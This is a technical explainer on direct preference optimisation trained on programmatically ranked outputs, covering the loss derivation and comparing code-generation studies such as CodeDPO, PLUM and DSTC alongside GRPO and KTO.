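# Direct preference optimisation with automatically scored outputs

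## How direct preference optimisation works when a program ranks the outputs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between outputs. Each training example holds one prompt and two outputs for it, one marked better than the other, and training raises the model's probability of the better output relative to the worse one. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established way of training a model with people's judgements.

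Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't require people to judge the outputs. The only judgement it uses is which of two outputs is better, and for many tasks a program can decide that. The program can run code against tests, compare a final answer with the known one, compile a proof or compute a quality score. In one experiment in the 2023 DPO paper, a sentiment classifier ranked the outputs. Automatic checks cost little to run, and most give the same result every time they are run on the same output. They also repeat their mistakes, so training can teach a model to produce outputs that the check wrongly favours.

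### Probabilities, imitation and pairs

A language model produces text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a complete output is the product of these token probabilities, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

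$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $y_t$ its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that. The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. An output of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about seven in ten billion. Training code therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (about −21 in this example). The model being trained is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its adjustable weights.

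The simplest way to train a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of good outputs given their prompts. SFT is limited because it uses no examples of bad outputs. Suppose a correct sorting function and a broken one differ only in the direction of a single comparison. Training on the correct function raises the probability of all its tokens, nearly all of which also occur in the broken one, so the broken function may well become more likely too. A preference pair lets training contrast a better output with a worse one. It consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a dispreferred output $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").

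### From a reward to a loss

DPO starts from the objective that RLHF already used. Suppose some function $r(x,y)$ gives every output a reward. Training should find the policy whose outputs earn a high reward on average, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a frozen copy of the model that training began with:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

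The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Beta is the weight on this penalty, so a smaller beta allows the policy to move further from the reference model.

This objective has an exact solution. Moving both terms under one average and taking out a factor of $-\beta$ turns it into

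$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all outputs. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

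For example, if a program scores 1 for passing a test suite and 0 for failing, and beta is 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of every passing program by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, before normalising. If the reference model passes 10% of the time, the optimal policy passes 99.96% of the time. The optimal policy only reweights programs that the reference model could already write, and the passing programs keep the same proportions relative to each other.

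Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{1000}$ outputs of length 200 alone. The step that gives DPO its name is to solve the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward. The first term on the right, called the implicit reward, is easy to compute from the two models' log-probabilities.

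To connect rewards with comparisons, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two items. It makes the probability that one output beats another depend only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. (This is also why the two outputs of a pair must share a prompt.) What remains is the reward margin, the implicit reward of the preferred output minus that of the dispreferred one:

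$$m=\beta\,(u_w-u_l),\qquad u_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the log-ratios of the two outputs. Each is the policy's log-probability of that output minus the reference model's.

DPO maximises the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the labels in the data by minimising its loss, the average of $-\log\sigma(m)$ over all pairs. Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so engineers can compute them once in advance.

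The gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training steps against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the dispreferred one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights each pair. It approaches 1 as the margin becomes more negative and 0 as it becomes more positive, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly relative to the reference model.

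### One pair in numbers

Suppose beta is 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper, and that partway through training the policy's log-probability is 2 higher than the reference model's for the preferred output and 3 lower for the dispreferred output. The policy is then about 7.4 times ($e^2$) as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred output, and about a twentieth ($e^{-3}$) as likely to produce the dispreferred one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0.

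| Reward margin | Modelled chance that the preferred output wins | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The policy can still favour the worse output when the margin is positive. Suppose the reference model gave the preferred output a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred one −30. After the changes above, the policy has them at −38 and −33, so the margin is positive but the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the worse output. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, therefore distinguish reward accuracy, which measures how often the margin is positive, from ranking accuracy, which measures how often the policy gives the preferred output the higher probability.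 A low loss does not determine the individual probabilities either. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5 as +2 and −3, although the preferred output has then become less likely than it was before training.

How large should the margin get? Let $g$ be the true probability that the first output of a pair wins the comparison. Over many repeated comparisons the average loss on that pair is $-g\log\sigma(m)-(1-g)\log\sigma(-m)$, which is smallest where $\sigma(m)=g$. The ideal margin is therefore

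$$m^*=\log\frac{g}{1-g}$$

The formula for the ideal margin, $\log(g/(1-g))$, has no beta in front because the margin already includes it. Dividing the ideal margin by beta gives the difference between the two log-ratios. Chen, Malladi and colleagues express this as a change in odds, where the odds between the two outputs should differ from the reference model's odds by a factor of $(g/(1-g))^{1/\beta}$. With $g$ at 0.9, the ideal margin is about 2.2. At a beta of 0.1, the odds must then shift by a factor of $9^{10}$, or roughly 3.5 billion, which is plausible because the probabilities of whole outputs are so small.

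When $g$ is 1 the ideal margin is infinite. With human raters this case is an idealisation, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against confusing it with a dataset that records only one rater's vote. With a deterministic test suite it is the normal case, because a passing program beats a failing one every time the tests run. The Bradley-Terry model fits these results badly. If passing were worth a reward of 1 and failing 0, the model would have the passing program win only 73% of comparisons, but in the data it wins all of them. DPO on the same labels therefore does not converge to the finite optimum that the reward formula gave for pass and fail. Each pair keeps pushing its margin higher, though ever more weakly, until the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and the effect of other pairs on the same weights stop it.

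### Sample, check, pair, train

Usually, the model writes several outputs for each prompt, a program scores them, a selection rule picks a better and a worse one, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. For example, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, collected programming problems with unit tests (small input-output checks) from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, and had a code model write eight programs per problem. They labelled a program preferred if its results matched the expected ones, and dispreferred otherwise. They then drew one passing and one failing program at random from each problem, which gave about 3,000 pairs.

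A problem yields a pair only if some of its programs pass and others fail, so the recipe favours problems of medium difficulty. If a model solves a problem half the time, eight attempts have a more than 99% chance of including both a pass and a failure. If it solves the problem one time in a hundred, the chance is about 8%, so most such problems drop out of the training set. Problems that the model nearly always solves drop out for the same reason.

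Miao and colleagues trained three models of about 7 billion parameters each and tested them on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, each in its original form and in a stricter version with many more tests. DPO raised all twelve scores. On the original HumanEval, CodeQwen1.5 7B gained the most, going from 136 to 144 correct out of 164. For comparison, they trained each model by SFT on the passing programs alone, a method known as rejection sampling fine-tuning. This lowered nine of the twelve scores, left two unchanged and raised one, although they write that it helped, only less than DPO. These are small models from 2024, and several of the differences amount to a handful of problems, but the pattern fits the sorting-function example above. Both methods used the same passing programs, and the gain came when the failing ones were included in the loss.

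Results also depend on which model generated the outputs in the pairs. On-policy data are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data come from another model. Miao and colleagues compared the two by training CodeQwen1.5 and the somewhat weaker DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on each other's pairs. CodeQwen1.5 still improved, though less than it did on its own pairs. DeepSeek-Coder scored lower than before training on three of the four benchmarks, even though its pairs came from the stronger model.

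On-policy pairs plausibly help because they contain the model's actual errors. The gradient lowers the probability of the rejected output, which does little good if the model was never going to produce it. The pairs become outdated as the policy changes during training, so some teams sample new ones from the updated model and train again.

Pairs can also be chosen by score instead of drawn at random. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 machine translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human one. They paired the highest-scoring translation with the lowest-scoring, which gives the clearest contrast the samples allow.

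### What each kind of check can detect

Everything DPO learns about quality in this setting comes through the check, so its blind spots become the model's.

A test suite measures a program's behaviour only on the inputs it contains. It does not measure whether anyone could maintain the code, and it checks speed only if someone sets a time limit. Benchmark figures from Miao and colleagues show how much a limited suite can miss. Before any DPO training, CodeQwen1.5 passed the original tests on 136 HumanEval problems but the expanded tests on only 127, so nine incorrect programs had passed the original tests. In a training set, each of those programs could have been used as a preferred output.

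Answer matching is the usual check in mathematics. A program extracts the final answer, compares it with the known one and returns 1 or 0. It does not check the steps in between, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a lucky guess or two errors that cancel is scored as fully correct. The program can also reject a right answer written in an unexpected form, such as a fraction when the known answer is a decimal.

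Proof compilers are the strictest of the common checks. In a system such as Lean or Isabelle, the model writes its proof in a formal language, and the compiler accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. The compiler cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, so it will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated one. Its pass-or-fail result also does not distinguish a proof that fails at the last line from one that made no progress.

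Quality metrics score outputs on a scale, so they can rank outputs that aren't simply right or wrong. However, they only approximate quality, and training can raise the score while making the outputs worse. In Chinese-to-English translation experiments by Chen, Yang and colleagues, plain DPO with a beta of 0.1 raised the score on BLEURT, the metric used to choose the training pairs, from 61.6 to 67.7, the highest of any run in that comparison. But the translations were repetitive and about three times as long as they should have been, and their score on COMET, another learned metric that wasn't used to choose the pairs, fell from 77.9 to 70.2. If the team had checked only BLEURT, they would have chosen their worst model. Runs with a higher beta did not have this problem.

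The last kind of check is a verifier model, which reads the output and gives a verdict. It can check properties that no ordinary program can compute, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it is also the least reliable kind of check. In a review of ways to evaluate models, Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that model judges have various biases and that several studies have found that they overlook violations of instructions. A verifier may also give different verdicts on different runs, in which case $g$ falls below 1 and the ideal margin is finite.

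### What DPO keeps of a score

Many checks return more than a win or a loss. Miao and colleagues quote a scoring rule for code, proposed by Le and colleagues in 2022, that gives +1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for crashing while running and −1 for failing to compile. The score gap is 2 between a program that passes and one that does not compile, but only 0.3 between one that fails a test and one that crashes. DPO treats the two pairs identically because its loss depends on which output scored higher and not on the size of the gap.

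Nobody needs to decide whether a compile error deserves −1 or −5, because any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order produces the same dataset. But keeping only the order discards the size of the gaps between scores, which is a drawback when the gaps are meaningful. Gap size can affect the dataset only through the choice of pairs, as when Chen, Yang and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of 32 translations.

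Miao and colleagues make the bolder claim that DPO recovers fine distinctions that the scoring rule does not make. They show two wrong programs for one problem, which the scoring rule rates equally, and report that the trained model's implicit reward is about 1.05 higher for one than for the other. The task was to return 0 if the digits of the smallest number in a list add up to an odd number, and 1 otherwise. The favoured program adds up the digits correctly but always returns the opposite of the right answer. The other never adds the digits and is right for some inputs by accident. A human reader might well prefer the first program too, because it is one small fix from correct, but a count of passed tests would put the second program ahead. It is hard to know from two hand-picked examples whether the implicit reward tracks closeness to a solution or something more superficial. Miao and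 colleagues also do not run the reinforcement learning method whose coarse rewards they criticise, so their paper does not test the comparison they argue for.

### Two relatives: GRPO and KTO

Reinforcement learning can use the same checks without forming pairs, and the most common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a fresh group of outputs for each question and a scorer gives every one of them a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes how far each reward lies from the group's average:

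$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive $A_i$ and lowers that of the rest, but limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one token's probability. If two of eight answers are correct and rewards are 1 and 0, $A_i$ is about +1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If four are correct, the values are +1 and −1, so each correct answer has more weight when fewer answers are correct.

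GRPO differs from DPO mainly in when its training data are generated and how much of the score it uses. GRPO keeps sampling from the current policy, so its data remain on-policy or very nearly so, while standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. GRPO learns from every output in the group, where DPO typically uses two. It also uses the relative spacing of the scores, so an output that scores far above the others in its group gets a larger $A_i$. GRPO needs more computation, however, because the model must generate text throughout training. The original experiments sampled 64 outputs per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than earlier algorithms did, because it judges each output only against the others in its group.

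*DeepSeekMath* scored the outputs with a learned reward model. Work from 2026 often uses a program instead. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with an answer matcher that returns 1 or 0. The original version of GRPO also includes a KL penalty towards a reference model, but this is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out. If every output in a group gets the same score, all the $A_i$ are zero and the question provides no training signal about right and wrong, a weakness GRPO shares with DPO.

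KTO removes that restriction. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it to learn from single outputs, each labelled good or bad, with no need for a partner. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. In DPO the dispreferred output plays the part of that reference point. KTO replaces it with a baseline $z$, which is beta times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, the value of an output is

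$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\hat r-z)&\text{if the output is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z-\hat r)&\text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

Training minimises the average of $\lambda-v$, where $\lambda$ is the weight for good outputs or the weight for bad ones, whichever applies. This is meant to move good outputs above the baseline and bad ones below it. The user can set the two weights so that one kind of example counts for more.

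This suits automatic checks rather well, since most of them judge outputs one at a time. A problem on which all eight attempts fail is useless to DPO but still gives KTO eight bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that it could equal DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models, likewise attributes KTO's robustness to imbalanced labels to its separate treatment of good and bad outputs. However, the 2024 comparisons across model sizes relied largely on human preferences between conversational replies, where a bad output is often just the less good of two. A failed test is a different sort of label, so those experiments do not settle which method makes better use of it.

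## Programs ranked by tests the model wrote: CodeDPO

Miao and colleagues could rank programs because their problems came from competition sites that publish tests. Most programming tasks don't come with tests. Someone who asks for a function that merges two customer lists rarely supplies inputs and outputs to check it against, and hiring programmers to write tests for 100,000 such requests would be very expensive. A language model can write the tests instead, but many of them will be wrong.

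The inputs for a test are easy to invent. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (Zhang, Cheng and Hu, 2026) points out that the expected output is much harder to get right, because whoever writes it has to know the answer. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models get whole tests right. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters, got 69% right on the short exercises of MBPP, but 30% on the competition problems of LiveCodeBench and 21% on problems from Codeforces. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B got 41%, 21% and 7% right on the same three benchmarks.

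*CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to get useful preference pairs from such tests. A model writes many programs and many tests for the same task, and a scoring rule uses the record of which programs pass which tests to estimate which programs and tests are reliable.

### Ranking programs with unreliable tests

A wrong test does less damage than one might expect. It demands an output that no correct program returns, so correct programs fail it, but most incorrect programs fail it too, since there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the tests are right. A correct program passes exactly those. An incorrect program passes a fraction $pa+(1-p)b$, where $a$ is its chance of passing a right test and $b$ its chance of passing a wrong one. Wang and colleagues prove that, as the number of tests grows, counting passes puts the correct program ahead with near certainty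 if and only if

$$p(1-a)-(1-p)b>0$$

With $p=0.3$, $a=0.4$ and $b=0.1$, the correct program passes 30% of the tests and the incorrect one 19%. Given enough tests, counting passes ranks the two programs correctly, even though most of the tests are wrong. But with 15 tests, the expected counts are 4.5 and about 3, so chance will often reverse the order. If $b$ is 0.3, the incorrect program passes 33%, and adding tests makes the wrong order more likely.

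The theorem assumes that programs and tests are drawn independently. This is doubtful when one model writes both, because it can misread the task in the same way in a program and in a test, which raises $b$.

Requiring a program to pass every test is riskier than counting how many it passes, because a single wrong test is enough to reject every correct program. Even if each test has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 15 are right is only 21%.

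### How CodeDPO scores programs and tests

Zhang, Li and colleagues started from about 100,000 functions in The Stack, a public collection of source code. A language model listed the programming concepts in each function and wrote a new task from them. The model DeepSeekCoder-v2 then wrote 15 programs and 15 tests per task, and every program ran against every test.

Each program and each test starts with a score of 1. In every round, a program gains from the scores of the tests it passes, and a test gains from the scores of the programs that pass it. Let $P_i^{(k)}$ be the score of program $i$ after round $k$, $T_j^{(k)}$ the score of test $j$, and $L_{ij}$ equal to 1 if program $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 if it fails. The updates are

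$$P_i^{(k)}=(1-d)\,P_i^{(k-1)}+d\sum_j L_{ij}\,T_j^{(k-1)}$$

$$T_j^{(k)}=(1-d)\,T_j^{(k-1)}+d\sum_i L_{ij}\,P_i^{(k-1)}$$

The damping factor $d$ controls how much each round changes the scores. The idea comes from PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

The paper's own small example has three programs and three tests, with $d=0.5$:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Tests passed | Score after round 1 | Score after round 2 |
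|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | pass | pass | fail | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Program B | pass | fail | fail | 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Program C | fail | fail | pass | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In round 1, program A gets half its old score plus half the scores of tests 1 and 2, which is $0.5+0.5\times(1+1)=1.5$. Programs B and C each get $0.5+0.5\times1=1$. Test 1 rises to 1.5 because two programs pass it, while tests 2 and 3 stay at 1. In round 2, program A gets $0.75+0.5\times(1.5+1)=2$. Program B now benefits from the higher score of test 1 and gets $0.5+0.5\times1.5=1.25$, while program C stays at 1. (The sample code in the paper updates the tests before the programs, which gives program A 2.69 instead of 2, but the order is the same.)

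A plain count would leave B and C tied at one test each. Mutual scoring separates them because another program also passes B's test. CodeDPO used a $d$ of 0.85 and ten rounds for its real dataset. With those settings, the three programs here score about 80, 49 and 1. The scores would grow without limit with more rounds, so only their ranking matters.

The table does not show that program C is wrong. If A and B misread the task in the same way, and tests 1 and 2 reflect the same misreading, C may be the only correct program, but the rule still ranks it last. Mutual scoring measures agreement, which is good evidence of correctness only when the model is usually right or its mistakes differ from one another.

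Tests that are too easy do little harm to the ranking, because a test that every program passes adds the same amount to every score and leaves the order unchanged. If all the tests for a task are like that, the programs get equal scores, and CodeDPO discarded pairs whose scores were equal or too close. This left 93,000 pairs, each with a high-ranked and a low-ranked program.

Another 21,000 pairs train the model to write faster code. To make them, CodeDPO treated the tests that the top-ranked program passes as reliable, timed the programs on those tests, and paired the fastest with the slowest. The whole dataset of 114,000 labelled pairs cost only about $80 to build and took around 40 hours on one server.

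### Does better ranking produce better models?

The team trained eight models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on the combined data, and all eight improved on HumanEval and MBPP. On problems that a model solved both before and after training, its new programs ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast as its old ones.

The more informative experiment varied how the preference pairs were made while keeping the model, DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, fixed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

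| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 57.4 |
| DPO, two programs paired at random | 21.3 | 48.9 |
| DPO, programs that pass all tests against the rest | 34.8 | 57.4 |
| DPO, most tests passed against fewest | 37.2 | 58.4 |
| DPO, mutual scoring (CodeDPO) | 42.1 | 61.4 |
| KTO, mutual scoring | 40.9 | 59.7 |
| SFT on the top-ranked program | 39.0 | 59.5 |

The DPO rows are in the same order as the accuracy of their rankings. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured this accuracy by generating 15 programs for each HumanEval problem and comparing the rankings with results on the benchmark's real tests. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.61 for passing all tests, 0.77 for counting passes and 0.86 for mutual scoring. Sampling only five programs and tests lowered the figure for mutual scoring to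 0.74, and sampling 50 left it at 0.86.

Mutual scoring also beat counting on the two other models in this comparison, by 6.7 points on Phi-2 and 4.9 on MagiCoder-S-DS. Five points on HumanEval is only eight problems, but the same result on three models is unlikely to be luck. The ranking may not hold up on difficult tasks, because HumanEval problems are elementary and generated tests are much less accurate on competition problems.

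Random pairs may have done so much harm because the model can memorise their labels. In theory, the ideal margin for a coin-flip label is zero, so DPO should leave the model unchanged. But each prompt has one fixed label, and training made up to ten passes over the data. Memorising these random labels lowers the probability of correct programs about as often as it raises it.

### How much of the gain is imitation?

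"Self-generated" in the full title of *CodeDPO* refers to DeepSeekCoder-v2, which wrote both the programs and the tests. The models trained on this data were different and much weaker. A small model should improve by training on a stronger model's programs even if the ranking is poor, so part of the gain comes from imitation.

SFT on the top-ranked programs raised DeepSeekCoder-1.3B's HumanEval score by 7.5 points, and CodeDPO raised it by 10.5, so a first estimate is that imitation alone achieved about 70% of the gain. The share was 79% for Phi-2 and 70% for DeepSeekCoder-6.7B. On MBPP it was lower, from zero to about half. CodeDPO scored 2 to 4 points higher than SFT on HumanEval and about 2 points higher on MBPP.

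The DPO rows also include imitation, because CodeDPO adds a weighted SFT term on the preferred program to the DPO loss to make training more stable. The comparison is therefore between imitation alone and imitation plus contrast. This is a reasonable way to measure what the dispreferred programs add, which is a few points, but it does not show how DPO would have performed without the SFT term.

SFT also benefits from the ranking, since it trained on the top-ranked program for each task. Some of its 7.5 points may come from selecting good programs, not just from using a strong model to write them. The comparison does not include SFT on randomly chosen programs, which would have separated the two effects.

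Imitating a stronger model can't fully explain the gains from test-ranked programs in general. *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) trained CodeQwen1.5-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, on programs written by DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct and sorted by tests. Its average score over HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions rose from 76.8 to 78.4. Training on programs from DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct, a model 25 times larger than the first source, raised the score to only 79.0, while training on CodeQwen1.5-Chat's own programs raised it to 79.3. These runs used KTO without an SFT term.

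### Other answers from 2024

CodeDPO was one of several attempts in 2024 to get preference pairs for code, which differ mainly in who writes the tests. Code-Optimise, by Gee and colleagues, avoids wrong tests by using problems that already come with tests. It pairs a model's own programs by correctness and speed, but as Zhang, Li and colleagues describe it, the data cover at most 384 different problems from the MBPP training set. When they reproduced the method, it raised DeepSeekCoder-1.3B from 31.5 to 34.2 on HumanEval and lowered MagiCoder-S-DS from 73.2 to 68.9. CodeDPO raised the same two models to 42.1 and 83.5. However, a rival team ran the reproduction, and CodeDPO had 114,000 different tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the ranking rules.

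PLUM uses a stronger model, GPT-4, to write the tests but not the programs it tests. For each task, GPT-4 writes a solution and a set of tests, and PLUM keeps a test only if GPT-4's solution passes it. The pass rate was 64%, 46% and 42% on the three datasets that Zhang, Diao and colleagues used. A test that the solution passes can still be wrong, since both can contain the same mistake. The model in training then writes 20 to 50 programs per task. Those that pass every test become preferred outputs, and those that run but fail at least one become dispreferred outputs.

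This design largely removes imitation as a factor, because every program comes from the model itself. SFT on the passing programs raised the average score of two of the six models, left one about the same and lowered three. DPO raised the scores of five models, and KTO raised the scores of all six. These results agree with those of Miao and colleagues.

PLUM also shows that the dispreferred programs need realistic mistakes. CodeQwen1.5-Chat's score fell from 76.8 to 73.9 when the dispreferred programs were correct ones that had been deliberately broken, for instance by swapping operators or shifting a loop by one. These programs still ran, but their mistakes weren't ones the model would naturally make. Restricting the dispreferred outputs to programs that did not run was also worse in most cases than using programs that failed tests.

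The results are close on the five models that both papers tested. On HumanEval, CodeDPO scored 0.6 to 3.1 points higher than PLUM on four of the models and 4.2 points lower on the fifth. PLUM used only about 1,500 tasks, compared with CodeDPO's 114,000, but it relied on GPT-4.

*DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) improves StarCoder2-15B-Instruct without a stronger model, by training it on programs and tests it wrote itself. Such data is poor to begin with. In an existing set of StarCoder2's answers, built using its own tests, only 48% were correct according to tests written by a model with 236 billion parameters.

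The method picks a preferred program and a test to go with it, then a dispreferred program and its test:

- The preferred program is the one that passes the most tests.
- Its test is the hardest one it passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
- The dispreferred program's test is the easiest one that at least one program fails.
- The dispreferred program is the one that passes the fewest tests among those that fail this easy test.

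DSTC then joins each program to its test with a sentence stating that the code should satisfy the test, and DPO trains on the combined texts. This keeps the label accurate even when the test is wrong, because the program in the preferred text satisfies the test beside it and the program in the dispreferred text does not. The label does not indicate whether either program solves the original task.

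By the larger model's tests, selection with DSTC raised the share of pairs in which the preferred program was correct and the dispreferred one wrong to 36.9%, from 26.2% with a simpler baseline. Overall, 51.9% of DSTC's preferred programs and 16.7% of its dispreferred ones were correct. These figures imply that both programs were correct in 15.0% of pairs, both were wrong in 46.4%, and only the dispreferred program was correct in 1.7%. Most of the bad pairs therefore train the model to prefer one incorrect program to another.

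Training on simpler self-made pairs lowered StarCoder2's HumanEval score from 72.0 to 70.1 with DPO and to 62.8 with KTO. Training on DSTC's pairs raised it to 74.4 with DPO and 73.8 with KTO. On MBPP, plain DPO scored slightly higher than DSTC, at 76.9 against 76.4. The gains are small, and the joining step helped on HumanEval but not on MBPP.

The findings in PLUM and CodeDPO conflict on whether DPO or KTO makes better use of test results. KTO had the higher average on five of PLUM's six models, but DPO did better on all three models in the CodeDPO comparison. In PLUM, KTO trained on every program, including those left out of DPO's pairs. In CodeDPO, both methods trained on a balanced set of pairs, which gave KTO less of an advantage.

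### When SFT is enough

DPO adds only a few points to SFT in CodeDPO. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* that the value of adding DPO depends on whether a program can reach a known optimum. A program that passes all the tests cannot be more correct, so imitating it through SFT should be enough. But a fast program might still have a faster alternative that nobody has found, and there DPO may help the model go beyond its examples.

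They tested this on six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with problems from APPS, which comes with its own tests. Because they trusted these tests, their scoring rule gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, the reverse of CodeDPO's. They had 3,868 pairs for correctness. The table shows the percentage of 500 held-out problems that each model solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
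|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 22.0 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0 | 22.0 | 18.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 |

SFT beat DPO on every model, and adding DPO after SFT never helped. SFT was also better than DPO alone at training models to avoid security flaws and poor coding style, two other goals that Yin and colleagues class as having an optimum that can be checked.

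The case for adding DPO to improve speed is weaker than they suggest. The share of programs that were both correct and fast rose on four of the six models when DPO followed SFT, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two problems out of 500. The clearest benefit was shorter programs. Among correct solutions, the share shorter than the reference solution rose on all six models, for example from 86.8% to 97.2% on DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B.

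The result for correctness seems to contradict PLUM and the study by Miao and colleagues, in which DPO beat SFT. The most likely explanation is that the programs came from different sources. Yin and colleagues used solutions by human programmers and by models with 32 to 34 billion parameters, so SFT could teach the small models things they did not know. In the other two studies the model wrote its own programs, so SFT mostly repeated what the model could already do, and the new information was in the failures. CodeDPO falls between these cases, since its programs came from a stronger model and SFT achieved most but not all of the gain. No single study varied both the source of the programs and the training method, so this explanation is an inference from separate experiments.

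### Later tests of self-written checks

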